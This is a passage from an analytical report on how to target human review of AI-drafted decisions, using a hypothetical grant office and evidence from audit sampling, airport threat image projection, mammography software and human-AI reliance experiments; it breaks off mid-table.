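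*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, points out that rare errors also require larger samples. If only 0.2 percent of unflagged drafts were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors more than half the time. Another ACEDS article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that sampling only the items a search left out can overstate how much the search found. In the office, clerks correct 15 of the 30 errors in flagged drafts. An estimate based on those 15 corrections and the 20 errors in unflagged drafts would suggest that the process catches 43 percent of errors. The real figure is 30 percent, because clerks miss the other 15 errors in flagged drafts. The sample should therefore include drafts that clerks have already reviewed.

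The lawsuit also shows how to use the errors a sample finds. In the procedure Favro's order describes, the parties look at what kind of documents the sample turned up, then decide whether to search for more. If the office's auditors find a misread tax return, they can pull every unflagged file that contains a tax return. This targeted search can find far more errors per hour than further random reading, but it can't replace the random sample for estimating how many errors remain.

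### Planted errors

An audit happens after the clerk has signed, whereas planting errors is meant to improve the clerk's own checking, because people miss more of what they rarely see. The office would mix drafts with known mistakes into the unflagged pile and tell the clerk after each one whether they had caught the mistake. Twenty-six planted drafts a month would bring the error rate in the pile back to about 5 percent, the rate before the trigger removed the doubtful files.

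Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in one display in ten. In some sessions the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and afterwards showed students where it was. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with 81 people and two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. The improvement is modest, but larger than that from several other remedies Becker and colleagues review, including making people wait before answering.

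The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for either a T or an O and every planted display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter but didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. A clerk who keeps meeting planted payslip errors may therefore become quicker to check payslips and still overlook a duplicate application. The office needs to plant the kinds of errors that get through, and its random samples are the best source of examples.

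Airports have used the method for years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and immediately tells the security officer whether they spotted it. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system. They also cite officers who said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the American performance data are classified.

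One objection is that officers might learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. A projected bomb can look wrong, for example when it lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers at a European airport examined images from the airport's own system. About one in six projected images had this kind of alignment fault, which made the threat easier to find. But the researchers estimated that without these faults the overall miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent, so officers were mostly recognizing the threats rather than the faults.

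Realism was a bigger problem. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded threats in uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the official figure overstates how well officers would detect real threats. Planting errors in tidy grant files would likewise overstate how well clerks catch real errors.

Another objection is that planted drafts deceive staff. Airports address this by revealing each fake immediately, and a grant office could also tell its staff in advance that some drafts are planted. The software would have to stop planted drafts from reaching a household.

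Wasted effort is the more serious objection for the office. Reading 26 planted drafts for ten minutes each takes more than four hours a month. Planting errors also doesn't make the other files worth a full reading, because clerks who read all 900 unflagged drafts closely would correct about 10 errors and create about 44. Planted errors are useful only for keeping a quick look effective. They are also a poor basis for judging individual clerks. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until there is enough for statistical analysis. A clerk who caught 20 of 26 planted errors could have a true catch rate from under 60 to almost 90 percent.

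### Looking before the flags appear

A clerk who reviews a draft before seeing whether it was flagged can't be reassured by the absence of a flag. American regulators applied this principle to the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms. Under the approval recorded in the Food and Drug Administration's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the ImageChecker system was to bring suspicious areas to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. The manufacturer's manual, Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), adds that a missing mark should not dissuade a radiologist from following up a finding. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes both instructions as FDA requirements.

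Nover and colleagues report one study in which radiologists found 41 of 49 lesions and the software found 40. If the 49 were all the lesions that either found, the software found eight that the radiologists had missed and left nine of theirs unmarked. But the radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of its marks, and the share of women called back rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the radiologists had seen the marks from the start.

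There is little direct evidence on how far radiologists followed the rule. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* says that they generally look at the marks after making their own interpretation, but gives no measurement. By 2012, American radiologists were using the software on 83 percent of digital screening mammograms, so breaking the rule in even a small share of cases would have affected many women. In Hologic's description of the workflow, the radiologist chooses when to display the marks, so following the rule depends on individual discipline. Even following it may not be enough, since the radiologists in Ciatto and colleagues' study first read every mammogram without prompts and still dropped many of their suspicions later.

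The rule no longer covers all such software. According to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, a copy of an FDA record, the FDA moved these products to a lower risk class in 2020, and the rules for that class require the labeling to describe the intended reading procedure. Innolitics describes MammoScreen 4, which the FDA cleared in 2025, as a "concurrent" aid, so radiologists can see its marks during the first reading. By contrast, the FDA cleared the chest X-ray product VisiRad XR for use only after the physician's initial interpretation, according to FDA's *Indications for Use*.

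The grant office could enforce the order by hiding the flags until the clerk has recorded any doubts. Suppose the clerk spends one minute on each of the 1,000 files, notices a fifth of the 20 errors in unflagged drafts, and raises doubts about 5 percent of the correct unflagged drafts. The first look takes nearly 17 hours, and following up the 48 doubts about unflagged drafts takes another eight. At the earlier prices, this time costs about as much as three wrong decisions, and it prevents four if the follow-up settles each doubt correctly. If the clerk noticed only a tenth of the errors, the check would cost more than it saved.

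### Telling clerks what the trigger misses

Some manufacturers publish their software's miss rates. Hologic's manual gives the share of cancers that ImageChecker marks at each of its three settings, with separate figures for masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits).

| Setting | Calcifications marked | Masses marked | False marks per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 83% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 1.5 |
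| 2 | 97% | 90% | 2.0 |

Little research has tested whether such a figure makes people check unmarked cases again. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory experiments described earlier, in which only a strong warning about prompts reduced over-reliance. Lim and colleagues told users of their browser extension that it classified faulty arguments with an average accuracy of 84 percent, and over-reliance still came up as a concern. Their study had no comparison group without the figure, so it can't show whether the figure helped.

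An accuracy figure is also the wrong number for this purpose, because it combines false flags with missed errors. "About 20 of this month's 900 unflagged drafts are wrong" would be more useful to a clerk. But accurate information doesn't always lead to more checking. A clerk who had assumed that one unflagged draft in ten was wrong would have good reason to check less after learning that the rate is one in 45. Disclosure helps most where clerks overrate the trigger, as some readers did in Alberdi and colleagues' study.

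### Resetting the threshold

The office can also use the errors found in samples to check whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose it has audited 30 unflagged drafts a month for a year and found eight errors in 360 drafts. When it sorts those drafts by the system's confidence, six of the errors are among the 40 with the lowest confidence, just outside the flagged group, and two are among the other 320.

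The error rate in the group of 40 is 15 percent, above the 12.7 percent at which a review breaks even. Extending the flags to drafts like these would add about 100 reviews a month. At the earlier rates, those reviews would correct 7.5 errors, create 4.25 and cost as much as two wrong decisions, for a net gain equivalent to avoiding just over one wrong decision a month. The error rate among the other drafts is 0.6 percent, so flagging them would not be worthwhile.

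However, six errors in 40 is weak evidence, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent. The office also chose the group after seeing where the errors were, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Before moving the threshold, it should draw a fresh sample from drafts in that band of confidence. That would answer the question much faster than more sampling across the whole pile.

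Lowering the threshold for a flag usually gives diminishing returns. At Hologic's settings, allowing another half a false mark per case first raises the share of masses marked by five percentage points, but the next half raises it by only two. Hologic installed the software at the middle setting for masses and the most sensitive one for calcifications. The grant office likewise needs separate thresholds for refusals and grants.

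If the sampled errors are spread evenly across confidence levels, or cluster at the top, a new threshold won't catch them efficiently. To catch these confident errors, the office needs another signal, such as a rule that flags every file with a particular document. A sample also applies only to the pile it came from. In the patent case, the null set had grown by about 72,000 documents by the time Favro wrote his order, and the original sample gave no information about the new ones. An office that replaces its AI model also has to take a new sample.

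## Targeted against blanket friction: the comparative evidence

An office that samples its unflagged drafts learns how many errors its trigger misses. It still doesn't know whether friction on every draft, or on none, would have worked better, because all its clerks follow the same rule. To find out, someone has to give different clerks different rules and compare the results.

### The comparison that would settle it

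Suppose the office randomly assigned its clerks to four groups and gave each group the same 1,000 files, for which the office already knew the right decisions. The first group could approve any draft with a click. The second would have to spend ten minutes reviewing every draft. The third would do this only for the 100 drafts that the trigger picked, and the fourth for 100 drafts picked at random.

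The random group separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of being made to stop. Clerks who have to pause now and then may stay more alert on all their files, wherever the pauses fall. If clerks did equally well whether the pauses fell on chosen files or random ones, the trigger would add nothing.

Suppose that friction affects only the drafts it falls on, and that clerks sign all the others unread. With the earlier review rates (half of the errors corrected, one correct draft in twenty spoiled), the four groups would get these results:

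| Friction on | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions left | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All 1,000 drafts | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 167 |
| 100 drafts chosen by the trigger | 15 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 17 |
| 100 random drafts | 2.5 | 4.75 | 52.25 | 17 |

Real clerks would probably catch some errors by skimming, so the experiment also has to count errors in the drafts without friction. If the group with the trigger caught fewer of the 20 unflagged errors than the group with no friction did, the missing flags would have made clerks less careful.

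That last measurement requires a very large experiment. Researchers would need about 290 unflagged errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate on those errors from 30 to 20 percent. The office produces 20 such errors per 1,000 drafts, so each group would have to work through about 14,500 drafts, more than a year's applications.

Researchers usually keep their experiments small by making the AI wrong much more often, on a quarter or even 40 percent of cases. People who see that many errors have better reason to check than a clerk who sees one in twenty, so experiments may overstate how useful friction would be in the office. Most experiments also compare friction on every case only with no friction. Of those closest to the full comparison, only one has a random group, and none has all four groups.

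### Friction on every meal

The best-known test of blanket friction is the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They analyzed data from 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs being compared. For each meal, participants chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to remove in one in four meals.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing function |
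|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance in the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, more than three times as many people found the right ingredient. But people working without AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all meals, they made no significant difference to accuracy.

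The two results fit together if forcing also made people miss some right answers. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that people found the ingredient on about 72 percent of those meals with explanations and 67 percent with forcing. This 5-point loss on three-quarters of the meals nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the other quarter. These rough figures, worked out from adjusted averages, indicate that using friction only on the meals the AI got wrong would have produced accuracy of about 61 percent instead of 57. Even with this perfect trigger, people would have been well below the 75 percent the AI achieved alone.

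The comparison may also overstate the benefit of forcing, because nobody in the experiment saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, and explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the 64 percent overreliance in the meal experiment may therefore have come from the explanations, and forcing might help less when compared with a draft that has no explanation.

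Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference on any measure between ordinary explanations and the version that showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain. However, they spread about 200 people over nine designs, three of which they did not report, so each design had only about 47 users and the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did not find the task harder. A clerk who used the software all day might be less patient than someone who spent 15 minutes on it.

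Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into two halves by score. In the higher-scoring half, forcing cut overreliance on the ingredient from 77 to 57 percent. In the lower-scoring half, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised how often participants made the best replacement from 2 to 11 percent in the higher-scoring half and from 3 to 6 percent in the lower-scoring half.

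Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already do well. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main effect, because they tested people who enjoy thinking and people who don't separately, instead of testing whether the two groups differed. When the AI was wrong, both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. People who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the other designs, while people who don't rated both kinds about the same. The researchers suggest that stricter friction might suit people who don't enjoy thinking, since they would benefit from it and apparently wouldn't mind.

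They also proposed a targeted design that would use the strongest forcing functions on a small fraction of cases where they were likely to improve the final decision. They thought the software should choose those cases based on the AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys thinking.

### Later tests of blanket friction

Later experiments have found that the effect of blanket friction depends on what people have to do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on execution plans, the lists of steps that an AI system proposes before it carries out a request. Their 214 participants did writing tasks in which the AI produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

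The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. In a separate study, 12 people tried both kinds while thinking aloud and found the "what if" questions more helpful. An office that asked its clerks which kind they found useful could therefore pick the wrong one. For a grant draft, a question about assumptions might be "This draft assumes that the payslip shows a normal month. Does it?"

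Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the most common forms of friction, but it often fails to protect them from a wrong answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. When the AI was wrong, people had first answered correctly 203 times, and they changed 94 of those answers to wrong ones. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers and changed 62 of their 1,193 right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 65 to 68 percent, but the AI alone was right on about 78 percent of the questions. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong suggestions people would have accepted if they had seen them from the start.

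Participants then answered a third time, with one of six kinds of help on every question. AI-generated questions meant to make people reflect didn't significantly improve accuracy, and neither did asking people to state their own confidence. Chen and colleagues suspect that both may have lowered performance by adding effort and making people overly critical, but the experiment couldn't settle this with only 18 people in each group. Showing the AI's confidence level, which takes little effort to read, did improve accuracy.

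In writing tasks, people can accept a wrong output and still keep their own correct answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people complete eight tasks each, writing answers to employees' questions from a company document with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. Forcing functions improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from invented material. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other. A clerk who has to write reasons before seeing the draft could likewise write good reasons and then paste the draft's reasons underneath.

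Ashktorab and colleagues also found that one of their forcing functions, Formulate, affected tasks where it was absent. It made people work out an answer before using the AI's, and they then used more of the AI's text on the tasks without it. The researchers think they were making up for the effort they had already spent. If clerks react in the same way, friction on 100 drafts would make them rely more on the AI for the other 900. In Collins and colleagues' trial of selective friction, by contrast, people consulted the model less even where no friction appeared. One study had 34 participants and the other had 100, and their tasks were quite different, so it isn't clear which reaction an office should expect.

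Forcing can also fail altogether, as it did in the experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, it failed especially among people with a low need for cognition, a pattern similar to the meal experiment's.

### Asking again only after a disagreement

A person's own answer can also be a trigger. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, showed people pairs of faces and asked whether both pictures were of the same person, which is the judgment a border officer makes when checking a passport. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs.

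In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's verdict either at once or only if they asked for it. Having to ask is one of the forcing functions from the meal experiment. In that version, people asked for the verdict on 26.5 percent of the face pairs. Overall accuracy was the same in both versions. When people didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its correct verdicts, and when they did ask, they usually followed the verdict. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They did so on 12.6 percent of the pairs, mostly when they seemed to doubt the verdict, and the score didn't improve accuracy either.

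In the third experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the AI's verdict visible from the start, and 40 in which they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. In that case, they could change their decision. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

| | Verdict visible from the start | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
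| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Accuracy was 92.3 percent with the verdict visible and 93.2 percent with the disagreement rule. The difference was not statistically significant, but both versions beat working alone.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. Their table for this experiment seems to contradict them, since both kinds of mistake fell, but the percentages depend on the denominator. Under the disagreement rule, people saw a right verdict only when they had already answered wrongly, and they kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time. When the verdict was visible from the start, people rejected only about 6 percent of right verdicts, but most of those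 verdicts matched what they would have answered anyway. As shares of all decisions, the figures favor the disagreement rule. The increase in under-reliance is easier to see in the first experiment, where people who didn't ask for the verdict made more mistakes on pairs the AI had got right.

When the AI was wrong, people ended up with the wrong answer on about 38 percent of pairs under the disagreement rule, compared with 28 percent when the verdict was visible from the start. In a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had made the same mistake, so nothing prompted a second look. These shared mistakes made up 28 percent of all the wrong decisions that remained. Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's real accuracy, so each person saw only three wrong verdicts per 40 pairs, and they warn that some of their comparisons had too few errors to be reliable.

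Disagreement works well as a trigger. It prompted a second look at about 15 percent of the pairs, and those pairs contained 74 percent of the AI's errors, nearly five times the share expected from a random selection. The confidence triggers described earlier achieved about two to two and a half times the random share. But disagreement works only if the person decides every case alone first, which takes seconds for a pair of faces. A grant clerk would need several minutes for each of the 1,000 files, and selective friction is meant to avoid that work.

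### More time for the doubtful cases

Rastogi and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment with a random group, reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They wanted to reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. Adjusting takes time, so they treated time as a budget to divide among the cases.

In a first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using details such as past failures and absences and the predictions of an AI that the researchers said was 85 percent accurate. In eight cases the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so that participants had good reason to disagree. People who had ten seconds for such a case disagreed with the AI 48 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people who had 25 seconds.

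Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. They assumed that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI has low confidence, but not when it has high confidence. In high-confidence cases, extra time might even make people less accurate by giving them longer to abandon a right answer. Under these assumptions, the best plan gives each high-confidence case the minimum time and the low-confidence cases the rest.

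The researchers tested the plan on 479 people and 40 students' records. Participants saw three pieces of information that the AI lacked, so they had something to contribute. The AI was right 60 percent of the time. The researchers counted its confidence as low when it was below 75 percent, which happened for 20 of the 40 students. Every group with AI help averaged 17.5 seconds per case.

| Group | Time per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and unsure |
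|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 25 seconds if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, confidence shown | 25 seconds if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people extra time on the cases where the AI was unsure barely improved their accuracy by itself. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people answered correctly 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent when the extra time was assigned at random. Accuracy on these cases rose significantly only when the software also told people whether the AI's confidence was high or low. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone might explain the improvement.

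The AI was wrong and unsure on about ten of the 40 cases, so a gain of 7.4 points on those cases over the group with equal time should have raised overall accuracy by nearly two points. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which suggests that people lost most of the gain on other cases, although differences this small could be chance. People without AI were right on 61.8 percent of the same cases, so the best targeted design recovered less than a third of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the wrong predictions.

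The experiment also provides rare evidence about cases without friction. When the software gave doubtful cases more time without explaining why, people agreed with the AI on 84 percent of the high-confidence cases, compared with about 88 percent in the groups given equal or random time. So they had become warier of the AI on these cases. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that lingering over the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was, and they report that explaining the allocation reduced this effect. The wariness was harmful because the AI was right on 70 percent of the high-confidence cases, and people had little chance of correcting its errors on the rest. People working without AI got only 29.8 percent of those remaining cases right.

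Even this experiment leaves the main question open, because it doesn't compare targeted friction with blanket friction of the same strength. No group had both the AI's help and 25 seconds on every case. The experiment compares ways of using the same amount of time, which is still useful to an office with a fixed number of staff. The results for a trigger that only slows people down are discouraging.

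### Other targeted designs

Two experiments described earlier weakly support targeting. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations helped more when they were targeted. Holstein and colleagues' bonus for working without the AI also helped more when targeted, but only by a very small margin.

In their chatbot experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave some participants a general briefing on manipulative tactics before the chat instead of warnings during it. These participants followed 60.0 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7 percent in the group with warnings. Only the warnings were significantly better than no protection. For example, half of the unprotected participants chose a lower-rated, more expensive hotel because the chatbot promoted it, compared with 13 percent of those who received warnings.

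The gap between the briefing and the warnings was not statistically significant in groups of 30, so this isn't clear evidence for targeting. The trigger also wasn't very selective. Of the 28 replies in each session, ten contained planned manipulation, and the software warned about roughly 13, catching nearly nine of the ten. Warning about almost half of the replies is closer to blanket friction than a grant office flagging one draft in ten is. No group received a warning on every reply, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the trigger worked better than blanket warnings would have.

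### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest experience of choosing whether to show many warnings or few. Software for ordering drugs can warn a doctor that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. These warnings are a stakes trigger, since the software ranks interactions by how much harm they could do.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, found that hospital staff followed the alerts more often when the software distinguished them by severity. Few researchers had measured this before.

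A ranking doesn't always have that effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts the result with a study in which clinicians using an electronic prescribing system were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. Clinicians who wrote more prescriptions accepted fewer alerts, and they were especially likely to override one when the patient had taken the drug before. An experienced clerk may likewise dismiss a flag on a household whose earlier grants caused no trouble.

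Another hospital went further and removed the less serious drug interaction alerts altogether. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after an urban medical center raised the alert threshold from "intermediate" to "severe". Before the change, doctors accepted only 5.3 percent of medication alerts, and 25.6 percent of about 242,000 medication orders triggered at least one alert of any kind. Afterwards, 16.0 percent of about 246,000 orders did, which is about 22,600 fewer interrupted orders, or roughly 150 a day.

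Doctors overrode nearly 95 percent of the alerts, so the old system took up a lot of their attention and changed very few orders. But they may have been right to override most of the alerts, for example when they already knew about the interaction and were monitoring the patient.

Acceptance is also the wrong measure for deciding how many alerts to keep, because accepting an alert doesn't necessarily prevent a mistake, and some removed alerts might have prevented one. To apply the break-even formula for flags, a hospital would have to know how many patients were harmed by intermediate interactions with and without the alerts. It would be hard to learn this by comparing two periods at one hospital, because serious harm is rare and other things change between periods. The drug alerts are good evidence that targeting reduces interruptions, but weaker evidence that it improves decisions.

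### The studies compared

The table lists the friction that people met and what the researchers learned about the cases without it.

| Study | Arms | Sample | Accuracy or nearest measure | Time or effort | Errors in cases without friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | No AI; explanations; forcing on every case | 199 people | Right ingredient: 42%, 56%, 57% | 30-second wait in one design | No such cases |
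| Ghosh and colleagues | No questions; two kinds of question; both | 214 people | Least overreliance with questions about assumptions | No extra mental load from those questions | No such cases |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Forcing present or absent | 34 people | Better answers overall, no significant protection from invented material | Own answer first in one design | More AI text used in one design |
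| Kokje and colleagues, third experiment | No AI; verdict at once; verdict after a disagreement | 86 people | 92.3% at once, 93.2% after a disagreement | Second decision on about 15% of pairs | Measured: 1.92% of all decisions |
| Rastogi and colleagues, second experiment | No AI; equal, random or confidence-based time; the last also with confidence shown | 479 people | 61.0–61.9% in every group | 17.5 seconds per case with AI | Measured: agreement with the AI on high-confidence cases |
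| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | No protection; briefing; targeted warnings | 150 people | Followed manipulative advice: 71.7%, 60.0%, 53.7% | Written reply in one warning design | Trigger's misses counted |
| Collins and colleagues | No friction; friction by expertise | 100 people | No significant difference | One extra click | Accuracy measured on one topic without friction |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | No intervention; targeted or constant explanations | 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per group | Better with targeting when trust was high | Ten-second pause in one design | Main results cover the targeted cases |
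| *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | Alerts from intermediate severity up; severe alerts only | About 488,000 orders | Acceptance of alerts, not accuracy | Alerts on 25.6%, then 16.0% of orders | Not measured |

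## Breast screening: a large-scale test of selective review

The experiments that compared targeted with blanket friction each had fewer than 500 participants, and few counted the errors people missed in cases without friction. Breast screening programs have tried selective review on hundreds of thousands of women, and they eventually learn which of the women they cleared had cancer.

### Two readers for every mammogram

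Germany's program uses standard double reading. Women aged 50 to 69 have four X-ray images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them separately. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, both discuss the exam with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Some of these women then have a biopsy.

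Double reading resembles blanket friction, because every exam gets a second reading although screening finds cancer in only about six women in 1,000. Double reading also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which the screening program detected about 70 percent of cancers. Because screening programs are also short of radiologists, researchers in Germany and Sweden have tested ways to direct radiologists' effort. The German study used software to change what radiologists saw as they read, while the Swedish trial used it to determine how many radiologists read each exam.

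### Three exams in Germany

The German study, called PRAIM, ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The sites screened 463,094 women, and 119 radiologists read the mammograms, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Commercial software from the company Vara scored each exam. One model picked out exams that looked clearly healthy, about 60 percent of the total, and another picked out the 1.5 percent that looked highly suspicious. Three women's exams could go as follows:

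- **Clearly healthy.** The radiologist's worklist shows the tag "normal" next to the first woman's exam. The radiologist still reads it, typically in 16 seconds, and clears it.
- **Uncertain.** The software isn't confident about the second woman's exam, so it shows nothing. The radiologist reads the images as usual, typically in 30 seconds.
- **Highly suspicious.** The radiologist sees no tag on the third woman's exam and reads it without help. If the radiologist calls it suspicious, no alert appears. If the radiologist clears it, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. These exams typically take 99 seconds.

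In all three cases, a second radiologist reads the exam separately.

The software abstains on the second exam and adds friction to the third. As in the face-matching experiment, its alert depends on the person disagreeing with the software. This suits screening because radiologists already judge every exam themselves. The alert comes after their own reading, so its absence can't make them search less carefully the first time. The "normal" tag lacks this advantage because radiologists see it before they open the exam.

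The reading times don't show how much time the software saved. Eisemann and colleagues could measure them only in the software's own viewer, and radiologists would probably read clearly healthy exams faster than others even without a tag.

### Cancers behind the alerts and the tags

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software, and the control group had 201,079 women. In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 exams as highly suspicious. Radiologists had already called 1,726 of these suspicious, so the alert appeared on the other 2,233, fewer than one exam in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The screening program recalled 541 of those women, and 204 had cancer.

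One alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one exam in 155 across the AI group. The older computer prompts appeared on up to two-thirds of healthy women's mammograms, and radiologists learned to dismiss nearly all of them.

Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the result when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. For 59 percent of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software. The other could have found some of the same cancers without an alert, and one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus conference. The study also can't yet show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer.

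The software tagged 154,891 exams in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. The researchers also ran the software on the control group's exams, which allows a rare comparison of unflagged cases. The control group's radiologists, who worked without the software, found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams it rated normal. At that rate, the AI group's radiologists would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

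This could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is mixed. They sent 5.2 percent of the tagged exams to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1 percent in the control group, so they were no less likely to flag a suspicious exam. With only 45 cancers, the gap is at the edge of what chance would produce. Radiologists could also see the tag in the worklist before choosing their software, and some may have switched to their usual viewer when a "normal" exam looked odd. Even if the tags caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts probably helped them find far more.

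At an average of 39 seconds per reading, two readings of all 154,891 tagged exams take about 3,400 hours, or nearly 170 hours per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 95 women from this group for every cancer they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent above the control group's, and its recall rate would have been 15 percent lower.

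A small Turkish study suggests why human review adds so little here. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, ran different software on archived mammograms that included 105 cancers. The software put five of the cancers in its lowest-risk band, and the screening program's radiologists had found only one of those five at screening. Some cancers are hard for both software and people to see, but five cases are too few to show how often that happens. A program that stopped reading such exams would also have no human check if the software got worse.

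### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

PRAIM was not a randomized trial. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, and some read the exams tagged normal with it and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The AI group therefore had more easy exams than the control group. Radiologists switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that worked on all four images at once, and because colleagues with different viewers had trouble seeing each other's markings in consensus conferences.

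Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated how likely each exam was to be read with the software, given its two radiologists and whether it was tagged "normal". They then gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, and the least to exams read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used it.

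| | AI group | Control group |
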